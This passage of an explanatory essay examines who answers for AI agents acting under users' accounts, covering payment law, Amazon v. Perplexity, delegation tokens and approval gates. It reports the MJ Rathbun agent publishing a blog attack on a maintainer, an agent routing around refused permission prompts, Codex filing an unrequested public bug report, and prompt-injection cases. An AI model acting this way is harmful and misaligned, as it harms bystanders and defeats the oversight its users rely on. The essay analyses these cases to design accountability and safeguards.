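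An agent's unpredictability seems the weakest excuse, at least for anyone who knew about it. Wu cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that an AI program has no intentions for a court to examine, so the law should judge whoever uses it by an objective standard. A court would then ask whether it was reasonable to give this agent this account for this job, even if the particular mistake came as a surprise. An English judge said in 1834 that a master would not be liable for a servant who had gone off on "a frolic of his own", but a coding agent that tries something foolish to fix a bug is still doing the user's work.

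### Handing over a bank account

Payments have their own rules because the 1999 Act does not cover cheques or fund transfers. American rules on consumer bank accounts come close to adopting the view without qualification.

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits what customers lose to unauthorized transfers. The limit is $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the loss, and it rises if they delay. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, a customer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is fully liable even for transfers that exceed what the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

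The rule works against a customer who uses an agent, however a court describes the software. If the court treats the agent as a tool, the customer made the transfer. The court might instead find that the company running the agent made it, but the customer gave that company access. A customer whose agent pays the wrong invoice might still persuade the recipient to return the money, but the protection against unauthorized transfers would probably not help.

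Prompt injection is a less clear case. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized when someone obtained the customer's card or code by fraud or robbery. A thief who plants instructions for an agent gets the agent to use the code without ever obtaining it. The bank could argue that the customer handed over access voluntarily, while the customer could argue that the thief made the transfer and was never given access by anyone. Regulation E predates the problem, and its wording allows both arguments.

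Credit cards are somewhat safer to lend. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. Use is unauthorized if the person using the card lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit. Whether an AI agent's use qualifies therefore depends on the agency doctrines, and how those apply to software is uncertain. Businesses sending wire transfers get the least protection. If the bank follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. The customer can shift the loss to the bank by proving that the order came neither through someone it had entrusted with payments nor through someone who got in through its own systems. A company that had given an AI agent its banking credentials would find that hard to prove.

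### Amazon v. Perplexity

A federal appeals court has considered who acts when an AI agent uses a customer's account. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote that Perplexity had placed customers' orders in 2024 through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and had agreed to stop. Comet uses the customer's own account instead. Kaba accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google's Chrome browser and of releasing a new version within 24 hours to get around a block.

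Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute. Both laws concern unauthorized access to computers. On 9 March 2026 the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the assistant off Amazon's site. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she thought Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorized Perplexity, whatever its customers had permitted. She relied on a 2016 case in which a company needed permission from both Facebook and its users. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that stays pending appeal kept the injunction from taking effect.

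The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, reversed her on 4 August. Its three-judge panel decided that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't rule on permission. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) sets out the panel's reasoning. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who had accessed Amazon's site.

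The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that they worried Amazon's reading would expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

The word "tool" echoes the drafters' comment of 1999, and the outcome seems to support the view that the account holder is the real actor, but the judges deliberately kept the ruling narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and whether a company with more control over its agent might count as gaining access itself. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026)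 adds that they didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the statute requires. There has been no trial, and the judges were predicting who would win on the evidence so far. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the ruling stands while the case continues in the lower court.

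The reasoning depends heavily on where the software runs. Wu objects that many agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, now run on their maker's computers. The same user could give the same instruction to two agents and be the one who "accessed" the site in one case but perhaps not in the other. He proposes asking whom the agent was acting for. An agent that follows its user's directions would be presumed to have the user's authorization, unless the website shows that the company behind the agent was using the session for its own ends. This seems a better test than the location of a server, although a website will rarely know what the user asked for. Wu answers that websites can examine the agent's requests and get the rest through a lawsuit's disclosure process, but that would be slow and expensive for any website smaller than Amazon.

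Users may not welcome being treated as the ones with access. In a comment below McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves them if Perplexity is not liable. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who breach them by sending agents, Wu writes, but nothing in the record suggests it has done this to anyone using Comet's assistant.

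### Is there a right to delegate?

If people have to answer for what their agents do, it seems fair to let them choose the agents. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) goes further, arguing for a legal right of access. Airlines and social networks already use algorithms to get more money or attention out of their customers. An agent loyal to the customer could compare fares or filter a feed, but platforms can shut it out through their terms of service. Boulos wants the law to stop them from discriminating against people over the tools they use. His point about bargaining power doesn't depend on who employs him, but he is head of policy at Imbue, a company that makes tools for AI agents and would gain from such a right.

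Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill along these lines for discussion on 29 June 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026). Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would let users of any online platform with more than 50 million American customers appoint an agent to manage their purchases, posts and settings "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to provide an interface for the agent, but it could set reasonable security standards. It could also turn away agents that repeatedly facilitated fraud, whose providers hadn't registered with the Federal Trade Commission or whose users had withdrawn consent.

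In return, the agent would have to act with ordinary care, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and keep real-time records for the user to inspect. Its provider couldn't contract out of these duties. The draft also counts anyone who runs an agent for their own use as a provider, so a hobbyist who writes a script to buy groceries might have to register with a federal agency before using it.

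Platforms answer that they own the shop. Amazon compares agents to food-delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Kaba complained in the letter that Comet might not pick the best price or delivery option, that it didn't let customers add items to an existing delivery, and that researchers had shown attackers could hijack it. Kaba wanted Perplexity to identify its agent so that Amazon could monitor it and restrict harmful conduct.

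Some of Amazon's arguments are weak. The Ninth Circuit judges found little evidence of harm to shoppers, and customers can decide for themselves whether a clumsy assistant is worth having. Wu also notes that Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, completes purchases on other retailers' sites. Amazon's request that agents identify themselves is more reasonable, because a platform can't investigate fraud by hijacked agents if they all look like customers. But Perplexity had a reason to refuse, since Amazon wanted to use the identification to block its agent. Warner's draft would separate identification from blocking by guaranteeing access to agents whose requests the platform can verify. On those terms, users would have a right to delegate to an agent but not to have it pass for them.

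### Issue 1067 under these rules

GitHub's terms of service make users responsible for the content and activity under their accounts, so Balić was fairly clearly responsible to GitHub for the Wokwi report. If GitHub had suspended him for spam, blaming Codex would not have been much of a defence.

If a court extended the Ninth Circuit's reasoning that far, it would probably attribute the access to Balić as well. Codex's arrangement is much the same as Comet's. Its model runs on OpenAI's servers and sends back commands, but the connection to GitHub came from Balić's virtual machine.

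Wokwi would have a harder time holding Balić to anything. The Act of 1999 probably doesn't apply, because nobody was making a bargain. Even if a court counted a bug report to a software company as commercial, it would still have to decide what effect the report had in context, and the report promised nothing. The arguments about whether the agent had actual authority are fairly even. Balić had set it up to escalate problems when it got stuck, and reporting a fault to the emulator's maker is a natural step towards getting firmware to run in it. But a junior employee told to "escalate" would normally take that to mean telling the boss.

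A court might not need to settle that. Shaked reasonably took the report for Balić's, which matters for estoppel, but he seems to have lost only some time. Balić corrected him when Shaked asked. Balić also did not clearly ratify the report, since he explained where it came from and later closed it. If he had pressed Shaked for a fix, he would have come close to adopting the agent's words as his own.

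If Codex had bought a Wokwi plan that night to get further with the bug, Balić would very likely have had to pay for it. But he owed Shaked little more than an explanation for the bug report, and he owed that out of courtesy rather than by law.

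## The view that an agent should act under its own identity

On this view, every agent should have its own name and credentials, and the systems it uses should record which agent acted and for whom. If Codex had filed issue 1067 from its own account, Uri Shaked would have known from the start that a program wrote the report, and Balić would have had nothing to explain.

The most obvious benefit is more accurate records. If the agents that worked on the MIP*=RE proof had used their own accounts, the history would have been correct without anyone having to remember to add a co-author line.

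An agent with its own account can also have narrower permissions. A developer's account collects access over the years, and an agent fixing one bug needs very little of it. The developer can't easily trim that access, because they still need it, but an agent's account can start with none. If the agent then does something foolish, its owner can cancel its credentials and carry on working. An owner who cancels a borrowed token may cut off their own tools as well, and then has to guess which log entries were theirs.

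Recipients would also know when they are dealing with an agent, which they must know to apply any rules they have for agents. One project might refuse code from unattended agents while another welcomes it, and a shop might let agents browse but ask a person to confirm the order.

Giving an agent its own identity doesn't have to change who pays when something goes wrong. A company has to honor the orders that its purchasing staff sign in their own names, and the owner of a separately named agent could be just as responsible for what it buys.

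### Impersonation and delegation

Software can use a person's authority through impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, a service can't tell the agent's requests from the account holder's own. Under delegation, each request names both the account holder and the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) argues that delegation should replace impersonation. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard.

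The difference can be as small as one field. Suppose Maria, a developer, has an agent that opens an issue in a bug tracker. These are the decoded contents of two invented tokens for that request.

Impersonation:

```json
{
  "iss": "example-login",
  "aud": "bug-tracker",
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "issues:write",
  "exp": 1796083200
}
```

Delegation:

```json
{
  "iss": "example-login",
  "aud": "bug-tracker",
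  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-17" },
  "scope": "issues:write",
  "exp": 1796083200
}
```

Here `iss` is the login server that issued the token, and `aud` (audience) is the service that should accept it. The `sub` (subject) is the person whose authority the token carries, `scope` lists the permitted actions, and `exp` is the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. The delegation token adds `act` (actor), which identifies the agent. The login server signs the whole token, so the agent can't delete its own name without invalidating the signature.

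With the impersonation token, the tracker's log would show that Maria opened an issue at 3:12 a.m. If she was asleep, an investigator couldn't tell from the log whether her agent or a thief had opened it. With the delegation token, the log would show that coding-agent-17 opened the issue on Maria's authority, and the investigator could look up everything else that agent did.

If the website sees the agent's name as well as Maria's, it could also apply different rules to the agent's requests. It could hold the issue for review, limit the agent to five issues a day or block the agent without blocking Maria. If it sees only Maria's name, it can apply only the rules that apply to her.

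A maintainer reading the issue sees only the tracker's page, not the token. The page can show "coding-agent-17 for Maria" only if the login server supplied both names and the tracker's designers chose to display them. Neither token records whether Maria read the issue before the agent posted it.

Many real tokens also identify the app that obtained them. That wouldn't have helped with issue 1067, because Codex used a login that Balić had set up for GitHub's command-line tool. The token would have identified the same app if he had typed the report himself.

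Delegation works only if it replaces the borrowed credential. If Maria's own token is still on her laptop, the agent can use that instead, and no `act` field will identify the agent. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the American standards agency, warns that an agent running in a user's local account can impersonate the user and has broad access.

### How an agent gets a token with both names

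The usual way to obtain a delegation token is OAuth Token Exchange. OAuth is the family of standards behind most screens that ask a user to let an app into their account. An exchange goes roughly like this:

1. Maria logs in, and the login server gives her agent a token that represents her. The bug tracker doesn't accept this token.
2. The agent obtains a second token that proves its own identity.
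3. The agent sends both to the login server and asks for permission to write issues in the bug tracker.
4. The server checks whether this agent may do that for Maria. If so, it returns a short-lived token with her name in `sub` and the agent's in `act`.

The token exchange standard makes the agent's own token optional. If the agent leaves it out, the server may return a token with only the employee's name, so a company can adopt the standard and still have agents impersonating its staff.

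### Chains of agents

Agents also pass work to other agents. Maria's coding agent might ask another agent to read some server logs, and the token for that request could nest one actor inside another:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "log-reader-3",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-17" }
}
```

The outer name identifies the agent making the request, and the inner name identifies the agent that gave it the work. Under the standard, services are to base access decisions only on Maria and the current agent, and to treat the names of earlier agents as information. The nesting helps anyone who reads the log later but doesn't limit what log-reader-3 can do.

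That limit has to come from a rule that permissions may never grow along a chain. Maria's coding agent can have only permissions that Maria has, and the log reader can have only permissions that the coding agent has. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend this rule, along with a fresh check at every privileged action. They are worried about the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its permission for another agent that lacks it, because it takes the request as legitimate.

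With token exchange, the login server can narrow the permissions at each step, but the standard doesn't require it to. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, use cryptography to let holders add restrictions but not remove them. The issuer takes a secret key *k* and computes *s*₀ = H(*k*, *id*), where *id* identifies the token and H is a keyed hash, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Whoever holds the token can add a restriction *c*₁, such as "read only", by computing *s*₁ = H(*s*₀, *c*₁) and passing on *s*₁ without *s*₀. The next agent can add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove *c*₁ without *s*₀, which it never received. The issuer can use *k* to recompute the whole chain and check the token.

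Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, measured the effect of narrowing permissions in a simulated system with 8,100 possible actions. They ran 2,000 random scenarios in which an attacker had taken over a sub-agent. When the sub-agent held a copy of the main agent's token, the attacker could reach all 8,100 actions. When a separate program issued a narrower token at each step, the attacker could reach an average of 1.5.

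The size of that gap mostly reflects the set-up, since one sub-agent started with every permission and the other with only those for its task. Dantuluri and Sundi also work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind. Still, the experiment illustrates a real advantage of limiting permissions to the task, because the possible damage then depends on the size of the task rather than the size of the company. The task itself can still be misused, since a hijacked agent that is allowed to open issues can open a libellous one.

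Permission is harder to withdraw once it has passed through a chain of agents. South points out that if agents pass on restricted tokens without contacting the issuer, there is no clear way to tell every holder that Maria has withdrawn permission. Short token lifetimes help, and South also suggests tokens that work for a fixed number of operations. Reid and colleagues add that sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them is shut down, so the shutdown has to stop them too.

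### Bot accounts, apps and portable credentials

An agent can already act under a separate name, as simsong's agent does through its own GitHub account. GitHub calls this a machine account, and its terms require a human to register it and take responsibility for what it does. Readers see only the account's name unless the owner adds more to the profile.

GitHub also lets developers register apps that have their own permissions. An app can act as itself, under a name ending in "[bot]", or for a user. When it acts for a user, GitHub shows the app's badge on the user's picture, so an ordinary reader can notice the delegation. An app can generally write only to repositories whose owners have installed it, so an agent confined to an app couldn't have opened issue 1067 unless Wokwi had installed the app. A bot account could have opened it because the issue tracker is public.

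These arrangements work within one service. An agent that visits a shop its owner has never used needs proof it can carry with it. One candidate is a verifiable credential, a signed statement by one party about another that anyone can check against the signer's public key.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such credentials to tie each agent to a responsible human. The agent's name comes from its own pair of keys, so no company has to assign it, and a time-limited delegation links the agent to its owner. A website would check that the agent controls its key and that the delegation is genuine and hasn't expired. The design also fingerprints the agent's model and behaviour to catch an owner who swaps in a different model under the same name.

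Ramil and colleagues offer proofs that the design resists impersonation and stops agents from acting outside the time allowed. But the proofs assume the cryptography is sound, and cryptography can't establish that the owner is a real person, so the website has to trust whoever checked the owner's identity.

### Who recommends this, and what they can use

Specialists in login systems largely agree that agents need their own identities. South wants agents to prove what they may do for a user "while remaining identifiable as distinct from the user". NIST calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" and says that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to whoever operates them. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute, in a framework written for the Australian government, say that "agents should not operate under shared credentials or the credentials of their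 principal". They also want each agent's identifier to lead to a named owner. Advice from an international exchange on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 similarly calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and time-limited credentials that an agent can't pass on.

These recommendations rest mainly on long experience with employees and servers, since agents are new. They also suit companies better than individuals. An employer can register its agents and decide which systems they reach, but a shop can't control which agents its customers use. NIST concedes that consumers will keep sharing passwords with agents until the "secure path" is also the "easy path".

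Many of the basic parts were in place by late 2026, while most of the work specific to agents was unfinished.

| Specification | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives software limited access without the user's password | Standard since 2012 |
| OAuth Token Exchange | Issues tokens that can name both user and agent | Standard since 2020 |
| DPoP | Ties a token to a key, so that a copied token is useless alone | Standard since 2023 |
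| SPIFFE | Gives running programs short-lived identities within a company | In use |
| Verifiable credentials | Make signed statements portable between services | Standard, little used for agents |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the context of a request along a chain | Draft |
| WIMSE | Identifies programs across several systems | Draft |
| Web Bot Auth | Lets an agent sign its requests to websites | Draft, with early users |
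| FIDO credentials for agents | Tie an agent's login to its user's | Early work |

The largest gap is in controlling how permissions pass from one agent to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, has authorization rules that its developers revised on 28 July 2026. Dantuluri and Sundi found that these rules tie each token to one server but don't narrow permissions as they pass between agents or record the chain of agents involved. They also found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents, leave such controls to the developer. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from November, describes research systems that go further, including one that ties a signed credential to a single call.

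### MJ Rathbun

If an agent acts under a name that nobody connects with the person using it, that person can escape the consequences and has less reason to check what the agent sends than if it used their own name.

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code and that he had set this task aside for beginners.

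The account belonged to an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the opening, in which the agent complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and said nothing was wrong with the code. Shambaugh later found that the post had appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity on the account. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent.

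The operator eventually came forward but stayed anonymous. According to Shambaugh, they told him they had set the agent up as a social experiment, using the open-source program OpenClaw on a virtual machine. The agent had its own accounts to keep the operator's personal data away from it, and the operator switched between several companies' models so that no one company could see everything it did. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and they didn't explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

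Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He was the post's target, and the operator's story is hard to verify, but he gives evidence for each possibility.

The operator had done much of what the specialists recommend. The agent had its own accounts, and Shambaugh could recognize it as an agent, so he could apply matplotlib's rule. But the accounts had no link to a person. GitHub presumably had an email address for whoever opened the account there, but anyone can get an email address without giving a name. If the posts had appeared under the operator's name, the reply "dont ask me" would probably have been less common.

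One person can also easily run many agents under separate names. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in early 2026, had about 1.5 million agent accounts within weeks. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, cites research by the security firm Wiz showing that only 17,000 people were behind them, an average of about 88 agents each. Fifty agents agreeing on the forum might therefore have reflected one person's opinion.

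An agent might open several accounts under names it made up to pressure a maintainer into accepting its code. Giving that agent an official account would not help the maintainer much if the project still accepted messages from any account the agent could open.

### Can an agent have a reputation to lose?

People often behave well among strangers because they have a reputation to protect. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation can't work this way for agents built on language models.

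One argument for this view uses a result from evolutionary game theory. Suppose that helping someone costs *c* and gives the other party a benefit *b*, and that people help only those with a good reputation. Cooperation can then last only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation. If help costs 1 and is worth 4, people need to know the other party's reputation more than a quarter of the time. An agent that can change its name at will can push *q* towards zero.

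Keeping the same name doesn't solve the problem, because an operator can replace the model, instructions, tools or memory behind it overnight. A good record may then describe an agent that no longer exists. Punishment is also unreliable. Using a model doesn't normally change its weights (the numbers set in training), so any lesson has to be stored in outside memory, which the operator can erase. Criticism can affect what an agent does next, as when MJ Rathbun published an apology, but nothing would have stopped the operator from deleting that agent and starting another.

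The natural reply is to put the person's reputation at stake instead. If each agent's credential were verifiably linked to a human, recipients could complain to, sue or refuse to deal with that person, who would remember the experience and couldn't easily become someone else. The person could also change the agent's instructions or switch it off. On Moltbook, such a link would have let readers count 88 agents as one person.

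Hu and colleagues accept that this works when an agent has an identifiable operator. They think it works less well as chains of agents lengthen, because a human is blamed for events they barely controlled. It fails completely for agents that nobody owns, such as abandoned ones that are still running.

Long chains of delegation are a real difficulty, but a signed record of who delegated what would help locate the mistake, and narrowing permissions at each step would limit how much any one person had to answer for. Ownerless agents seem less of a problem for a website that requires each agent to be linked to a person, because it can turn them away. The reply therefore works fairly well where services enforce that link, but hardly at all elsewhere.

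It also leaves part of the objection unanswered. A link to Maria gives a shop someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't show whether her agent will behave as it did last month. Hu and colleagues suggest addressing this by tying an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change resets its record. They admit it is hard to decide how fine-grained this should be. An agent's memory can change with every task, so a strict version would leave it with almost no record.

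### What the link costs in privacy

A credential that connects everything an agent does to one person also makes that person easier to track. South warns that the records needed for accountability could be combined across services into detailed and sensitive profiles. The records can also leak. Moltbook's open database exposed almost 35,000 owners' email addresses as well as the agents' access tokens.

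Many people have good reasons not to give their names online. Someone might want to ask about an illness, or contribute to a project that their employer dislikes. They can often do these things under a pseudonym, and it would be odd if they lost that freedom by using an agent.

But a website can get most of the benefit without Maria's name if it can recognize her agent next time, knows that somebody is responsible for it and has some way of reaching that person. OpenID Connect, the foundation's login standard, already lets a provider give each website a different identifier for the same user, so two sites can't match their records by comparing identifiers. The provider would keep the real name and release it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. South also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which could let an agent prove it has permission without revealing who it is, though fitting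 them into existing standards and regulations is still difficult.

Withholding the name this way requires Maria to trust the provider, which can see where her agent goes. A system in which nobody could recover the name would protect her better, but it would also protect an operator who lets an agent attack a stranger.

Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. He didn't need the operator to be named publicly. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. If GitHub had been able to reach a verified owner, he could have made that request on the first day instead of waiting for the operator to come forward. Being able to reach the owner quickly seems worth some loss of privacy for agents that publish accusations or spend money. For an agent that only files bug reports, a labelled account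 and a working email address would probably be enough.

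## The view that agents may draft and only people may publish

Under Balić's proposed rule, an agent can run tests, look for known bugs and write the report, but the report stays on the account holder's machine until a person decides to send it.

The rule puts a person in control of publishing, the step at which the harm happens. The owner of a laptop can delete a bad draft in a minute, but once the same text is in a stranger's bug tracker, it uses up the maintainer's time, may disclose private logs and affects what people think of the person whose name is on it. Most of an agent's useful work comes before publication. Balić puts the share at 98%, which is a figure of speech rather than a measurement, but in his case the rule would have had almost no downside, because issue 1067 would have stayed in a folder until he woke up.

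A human decision to publish also restores the link between a person's name and their intention, which neither liability nor a label can do. If a person reads a text and chooses to send it as their own, their name on it means roughly what readers assume, even though software wrote it.

The rule is impractical for some work. A company whose agent answers 5,000 customers a day can't have somebody read every reply, and would do better to label the agent. The case for the rule is much stronger when messages go out as a particular person's words.

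### From draft to publication

The usual way to enforce the rule is an approval gate, a point at which software holds an action until the account holder confirms it. A gate for outgoing messages would work roughly like this:

1. The agent requests an action, such as opening an issue. A separate program intercepts the request and works out whether it would reach other people.
2. If it wouldn't, the program lets it through. If it would, or if the program can't tell, it refuses and saves the text as a draft.
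3. The program shows the account holder the exact text, any attachments, the destination and the account that will appear as the sender.
4. The account holder edits, rejects or approves the draft, and the program records the decision.
5. The program sends the approved version.

The program has to hold the credential itself, as a credential broker does, or the agent can bypass it. Agents do look for workarounds. For example, an interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several permission requests and then watched the agent continue by another route.

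Step 1 is harder than it looks because adding a guest to a calendar event sends an email, and the same `git push` can be private or public depending on the repository. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort 120 tools by consequence, such as spending money or sending something, and compared its answers with human labels. Yan then simulated a ban on each kind of action. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% that they shouldn't have. Referring the model's least confident answers to a person cut the misses to 11%. The test set was designed to include ambiguous tools, but errors of this size are a good reason to list the actions known to be private and hold everything else.

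A command's name can also hide what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. That code could post to GitHub. A gate on the connection to GitHub would catch the post, while a gate that reads only the agent's commands might not.

### Approving the exact words

Approval is worth little if the message can change afterwards. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe this problem with payments, where two managers may approve a transfer on a screen that doesn't match the file the bank later receives. They work for a company that sells a remedy, but the problem is real and applies to messages too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that an approval can also go out of date while a message is queued, for instance because a contact's details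 have changed.

Software can tie an approval to its content with a hash, a short string computed from the text that in practice no other text will match. When the account holder approves a draft, the gate computes

*h* = H(destination, text, attachments)

and stores *h* with the approval. Just before sending, it computes the hash again from what it is about to send. If the agent has changed so much as a comma, the two won't match and the gate refuses. The approval also needs an expiry date and a number that works only once, because otherwise the agent could send the approved message fifty times.

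AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* applies this to shopping. The merchant signs a checkout, which sets out what the customer would buy. The agent then prepares two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, each containing a hash of that checkout. The user sees the checkout and signs the mandates. The merchant completes the sale only if the hash matches the checkout it issued, and the payment company can check the same hash. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, says Google and Mastercard have handed this protocol and a related one to the alliance.

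The screen where the user approves a purchase must run predictable code without a language model. AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, and an agent that could write the summary on that screen could describe a bad purchase as a good one.

Some people use a hardware security key instead, a small device that holds a private key and signs only when somebody touches it. Software can't touch the key, so a signature is good evidence that a person was there. But most of these keys have no screen and sign whatever the computer sends them. If an agent requests a signature just as a developer is about to log in to something else, the developer may approve the agent's request by mistake. Some cryptocurrency wallets show the recipient and the amount on their own display, which helps with a payment, but a three-page bug report is too long to check that way. Even if the display could show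 the whole text clearly, a signature wouldn't prove that anyone had read it.

### Which platforms allow drafts only?

The simplest gate would be a token that lets an agent write drafts but not send them. Microsoft offers one for Outlook. According to its documentation, an app needs the `Mail.ReadWrite` permission to create a draft and a separate permission, `Mail.Send`, to send it. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* describes a connector that lets agents create drafts but never requests `Mail.Send`, so that a person has to send them in Outlook.

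The permission still lets the app read the whole mailbox and change a draft after the person has read it. From 31 December 2026, Microsoft (2026) will require apps to get an administrator's consent before changing sensitive fields in messages that are no longer drafts, but the ordinary permission will still let them edit drafts. A person who sends a draft right after reading it runs little risk, but one who waits until the next morning should read it again first.

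Gmail has no permission that allows drafting but not sending. Google offers a send-only permission, but the one that covers drafts, `gmail.compose`, is described as "Manage drafts and send emails", so an agent that can save a draft through Gmail's API can also send it. To limit an agent to drafts, a user has to put another program between the agent and Gmail that holds the token and refuses requests to send.

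One of GitHub's narrower, fine-grained tokens would almost certainly have prevented issue 1067. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that these tokens can't be used to contribute to public repositories where the user isn't a member, and nothing suggests that Balić was a member of Wokwi's. But this protection is accidental, and GitHub lists it as a gap that it is working to close, so it may not last.

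An agent can draft a GitHub issue without publishing it by writing a link that opens the new-issue form with the title and text already filled in. The agent needs no token to write the link, and the person reads the form and submits it. This works only if the agent can't control the logged-in browser, since otherwise it could submit the form itself. GitHub's draft pull requests are less suitable because anyone can read them on a public project.

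Slack apps normally need the `chat:write` permission to post. An agent without it can still deliver drafts through an incoming webhook, a web address that posts to one channel chosen during setup. If the account holder is the only member of that channel, the agent can reach nobody else, and the account holder can copy each draft to its destination.

### Do people read what they approve?

The main objection to approval gates is that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were harmful.

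Anthropic commissioned a much more worrying experiment, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting an automated replacement for these prompts, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But neither fact easily explains such a steep decline.

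Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that in 80 of them the user had let the agent approve its own actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

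Most of this evidence concerns shell commands, which are tedious to read and often hard to understand. People may pay more attention to a message with their own name on it. In Yan's main study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Of the 34 participants who had to approve every action, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling. This was a single post in a simulation, and a fairly alarming one, since it advertised an empty house. But it suggests that people can tell a public statement from a routine action when the prompt describes it in plain language.

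Claude Code's own figures suggest the same. Users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may just want something different, but they have to read the plan to know that.

The content of the approval prompt also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to review, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user wants the auditor to receive only summary totals, but a malicious note leads the agent to put raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer can't see the harm without knowing how the agent made the file.

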